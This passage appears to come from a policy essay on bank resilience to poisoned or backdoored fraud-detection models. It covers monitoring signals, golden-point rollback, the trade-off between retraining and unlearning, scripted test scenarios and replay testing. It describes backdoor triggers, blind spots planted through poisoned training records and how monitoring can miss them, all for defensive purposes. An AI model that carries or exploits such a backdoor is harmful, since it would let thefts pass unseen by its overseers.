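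Baviskar also suggests monitoring a model's explanations. The proposed index compares which features drove a score before and after an attack, on the theory that explanations change before accuracy falls. The index needs both the unaltered and altered versions of an application, but a lender would normally have only the altered one. It might work better after retraining, when a bank could compare how the old and new models explain the same payments, although retraining on clean data also changes explanations.

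Zeng and colleagues list the reliability of monitoring signals under attack as an open problem. For now, planting thefts and counting holds are probably the most cost-effective tests for a bank. Planted thefts can find some quiet failures, and a count of holds would catch a flood of them, but both tests could miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Six suspect versions

In week 12, the bank knows something is wrong but not when it began. Six versions of the model have been trained on the bad records, including one that has just gone live. Restoring the previous fortnight's version, as most engineers would after an ordinary software fault, would not help because that version has the same blind spot.

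CPMI-IOSCO uses the term "golden point" for the last state that a firm knows to be sound. Payment systems and clearing houses are meant to resume critical work within two hours of a disruption, but according to the toolkit this will probably depend on whether their data are intact. For a model, the golden point should include the settings, software libraries, training records and labels as well as the weights file. Keeping copies of these in storage that nobody can overwrite protects them from later tampering.

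Participants could look for the golden point by running the known thefts through every stored version. If the seventh-newest version blocks them and none of the six newer ones do, the bad records probably arrived in the two weeks after the seventh was trained. The seventh version doesn't have this blind spot, but it could have another that nobody has found.

The old version is also twelve weeks out of date. The toolkit distinguishes "fix-backward", which returns to a trusted state, from "fix-forward", which repairs the current one while it keeps running. Suppose the old version would miss 100 more new scams a day than the current one, at £2,500 each. By going back, the bank would lose £250,000 a day to stop thefts worth £100,000. It should probably keep the current version for a few days, add a fixed rule that holds payments matching the known pattern, and retrain the model in the meantime.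 If the attacker may have planted other blind spots, going back looks better.

After replacing the model, the bank still has to find the other thefts among the roughly 140 million payments that the corrupted versions scored in the ten weeks. If it rescores them all with the clean version and again finds 500 harmless disagreements for each day of payments, staff will have 37,800 payments to check, including the 2,800 thefts. At 3,000 a day, they will need almost 13 days.

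The search is much easier with good records. CPMI-IOSCO suggests that firms log an AI system's inputs, outputs, model version, confidence score and resulting action, and any staff override. Without an early warning, the work can take a long time, as it did at Starling. The bank corrected and tested its customer screening within 11 days of discovering the fault, and told the FCA six days later. A related review, prompted by an unsuitable tool for screening payments, covered almost 4 million past payments and did not end until September 2024.

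### Retraining and unlearning

Retraining works well if the bank can find all the bad records, but the ones it misses can recreate the fault. In the earlier example of 100 poisoned payments in a million, the bank would have to find at least 71 before a retrained model would block the pattern again.

Researchers have therefore studied machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. It can do better than retraining when some of the poison remains hidden, because weakening the link between a trigger and its effect can also disable poisoned examples that nobody found. *Potion* (2024) reports that its method healed 93.72% of the poison when only part of it had been identified, compared with 83.41% for an older unlearning method and 40.68% for full retraining.

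Later tests were less encouraging. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested several methods on image-recognition models whose backdoors worked every time. Ordinary further training left the backdoor working 100% of the time. The Potion method usually removed it, but in one test it also cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 18.2%. The paper's own method uses a small set of examples to learn how the corruption changes the weights, then subtracts that change. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 2%, but lowered accuracy by between 3 and 18 percentage points.

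Whether corruption can be undone also depends on its type. *MUBox* (2025) found that three methods that could undo swapped labels left backdoors largely intact, even though the tests assumed that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods deteriorate rapidly when the owner has found fewer than 80% of the altered records.

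Unlearning is therefore a poor basis for a bank's recovery plan at present. The experiments used images, whereas many fraud models are sets of decision trees, which a bank can retrain in hours. The bank's main difficulty is finding the bad records, so spending on tracking where records came from would help more than unlearning would. Unlearning could matter more for large language models, which are very expensive to retrain, but a bank that rents one would have to rely on the supplier to do it.

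### Scenarios that give away the answer

A scripted scenario has a weakness as a test of silent failures, because participants learn of the failure from the script and don't have to detect it. In the Bank of England's 2022 test scenario, an attacker changed payees' details at two firms with an insider's help. Breeden and Mackinnon state that the test "did not examine preventative or detective controls", although one of its aims was to explore how quickly firms could identify the nature of the disruption. The ECB (2024) likewise began its test scenario after every defence had failed.

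The French exercise gave participants slightly more to work out. In ANSSI's script for it, *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, the poisoned camera model first causes more false alarms than staff can handle, much like the flood of held payments. Participants learn of the alarms at 4:15 pm. At 4:30 they hear that people were waving strange symbols at the cameras, and at 4:40 the supplier announces that the training data had been poisoned. A real bank might take weeks to get from the first sign to the cause, and there is no guarantee that anyone would announce it.

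The Bank of England's 2024 test was better in this respect. FIN reports that it had three variations: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. In a suspected attack, managers must decide before they are sure, as they would have to with a doubtful model. But they start with a suspicion, which the bank in the quiet example lacked for most of the twelve weeks.

Defenders of scripted tests reasonably argue that a bank unable to recover when the organisers tell it the cause is very unlikely to recover without that help, and that a common script makes it possible to compare firms. Detection also takes too long to rehearse in an afternoon with senior managers. A separate test of detection should therefore come first, and the managers' exercise should start from its results. For example, if the bank's monitoring missed the corruption for ten weeks, the managers should begin with ten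 weeks of stolen payments and six suspect models.

Two of the seven sample scenarios in CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit are useful starting points. In one, an insider corrupts the scripts that check each day's settlement and alters the logs to hide it. In the other, an attacker edits the settings that decide the order of payments, and the operator finds out only when members unexpectedly run short of cash. None of the seven involves a corrupted AI model, but organisers could easily replace the payment settings with a fraud screen's cut-offs. The toolkit also recommends defining in advance what would count as a failure of each control, so that nobody can call a late discovery a success afterwards.

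### A test that does no harm

Testers can replay recorded payments through a corrupted copy of a fraud model, rather than corrupting the live one, and feed the copy's scores into the same alarms and reports that staff normally use. The recording should cover several months and include customers' complaints, released with their real delays. Engineers can replay it at high speed to test automatic alarms, but staff need to work through at least part of it at a normal pace.

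A replay can't reproduce every part of a real incident. Analysts can't call a customer about a recorded payment, so the organisers have to supply the answers. During the replay, thieves don't change their methods when the bank responds, and other banks don't cut the bank off. Staff who know that a test is under way will also check more carefully than usual.

Small live tests can fill some of these gaps. The bank can stage thefts between accounts it controls and see whether the payments get through and whether anyone notices. It must remove those payments from its training data afterwards, or the next model will learn to treat such thefts as genuine payments.

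The test also needs periods when nothing is wrong. Otherwise a team that stops the model at every small change would get a perfect score, though in real life it would repeatedly switch the bank to its weaker fallback. Organisers could prepare different replays with corrupted data, an altered model, crafted payments, a genuine new scam or no fault. They would not tell participants or facilitators which was which, and would measure the harm done before the team stopped the fault, the number of false alarms and whether the team named the right cause.

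### Results that would vindicate existing tests

If today's tests are good enough, banks that do well in ordinary outage and cyber tests should also find the corrupted models in such replays in time, using the monitoring they already have. If that happened across banks of different sizes, a separate AI test would add little, and supervisors could include an occasional corrupted model in the scenarios they already run.

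If banks found the fault within their harm limits in all of ten replays, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After thirty replays without a miss, it would probably be below 10%. The replays would have to include failures that are hard to notice, since almost any bank would pass if every replay involved 60,000 false holds.

Banks would also have to show that their fallback could process a full day's payments and that they could find a clean version without the organisers' help. If they did both but kept missing inconspicuous thefts, supervisors could leave the recovery exercises unchanged and spend the money on testing detection.
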